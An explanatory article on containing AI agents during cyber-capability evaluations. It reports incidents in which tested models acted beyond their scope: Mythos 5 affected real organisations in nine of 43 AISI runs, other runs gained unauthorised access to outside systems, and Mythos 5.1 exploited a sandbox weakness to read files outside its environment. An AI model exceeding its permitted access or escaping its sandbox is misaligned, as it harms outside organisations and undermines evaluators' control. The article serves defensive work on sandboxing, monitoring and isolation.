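AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That figure covers a wider range of actions than Anthropic counted in its own tests, and comes from a single exercise. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to outside systems, across many kinds of test, and found a far lower rate, with three incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts.

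#### Finding out what happened

Evaluators can't rely on victims to tell them about a mistake. In two of Anthropic's three cases, the organisation didn't know about the access until Anthropic informed it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth case, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's own first search had missed.

The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, about 2% of the total. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few outside evaluators could afford a review on that scale. Recording network traffic during the test, with an alarm for anything that leaves the permitted network, costs much less and lets evaluators stop the agent in time.

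In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from that month lists sandboxing in training and evaluations among the measures meant to block harmful actions.

#### Using the results to plan the test

onyxdigital argues that developers had already published the relevant evidence. Their reports contained accurate measurements of what the models could do, but nobody had connected those measurements to decisions about containment. An evaluator can draw that connection before a test begins. If an earlier model took over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, the evaluator should assume that the next one could do the same to the network that hosts the test.

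A software sandbox may contain flaws, and these tests measure how well models find flaws. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Still, a sandbox on a machine connected to the rest of a company's systems offers much less protection than the same sandbox on a separate network, where an escaped model could not reach those systems.

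Complete isolation is difficult in practice because most leading models run on their developers' servers, and the agent needs a connection to them. Cochise offers one solution, since only the computer running its planner has to be online. That computer's connection to the practice network has to carry only commands and results, and evaluators can monitor it.

#### What isolation costs in realism

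Turning off the internet can also weaken the agent, because it can't download a missing program or look up a newly published flaw as a real attacker's agent could. Web search made little difference in the original Cybench experiments, but those used short exercises and models from 2024. A long attack on unfamiliar software may depend much more on outside information.

Evaluators can recover some of this by installing the tools beforehand and storing copies of manuals and public vulnerability databases inside the closed network. That takes staff time, and they have to guess what the agent will need and repeat the work as the material changes.

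Preparing a test is harder with public frameworks because some copies contain serious flaws or backdoors. A tester who wants to match attackers' tools has to contain the model and the framework as separate risks, and keep the account keys for an unreleased model away from both.

By the end of July, Anthropic had suspended all cyber evaluations that might reach the public internet while it improved its safeguards, and AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default. Both decisions reduce the danger to outsiders, but they may lower scores on tasks where online information helps. Evaluators should report when an agent was tested offline, because an attacker's agent will have internet access.
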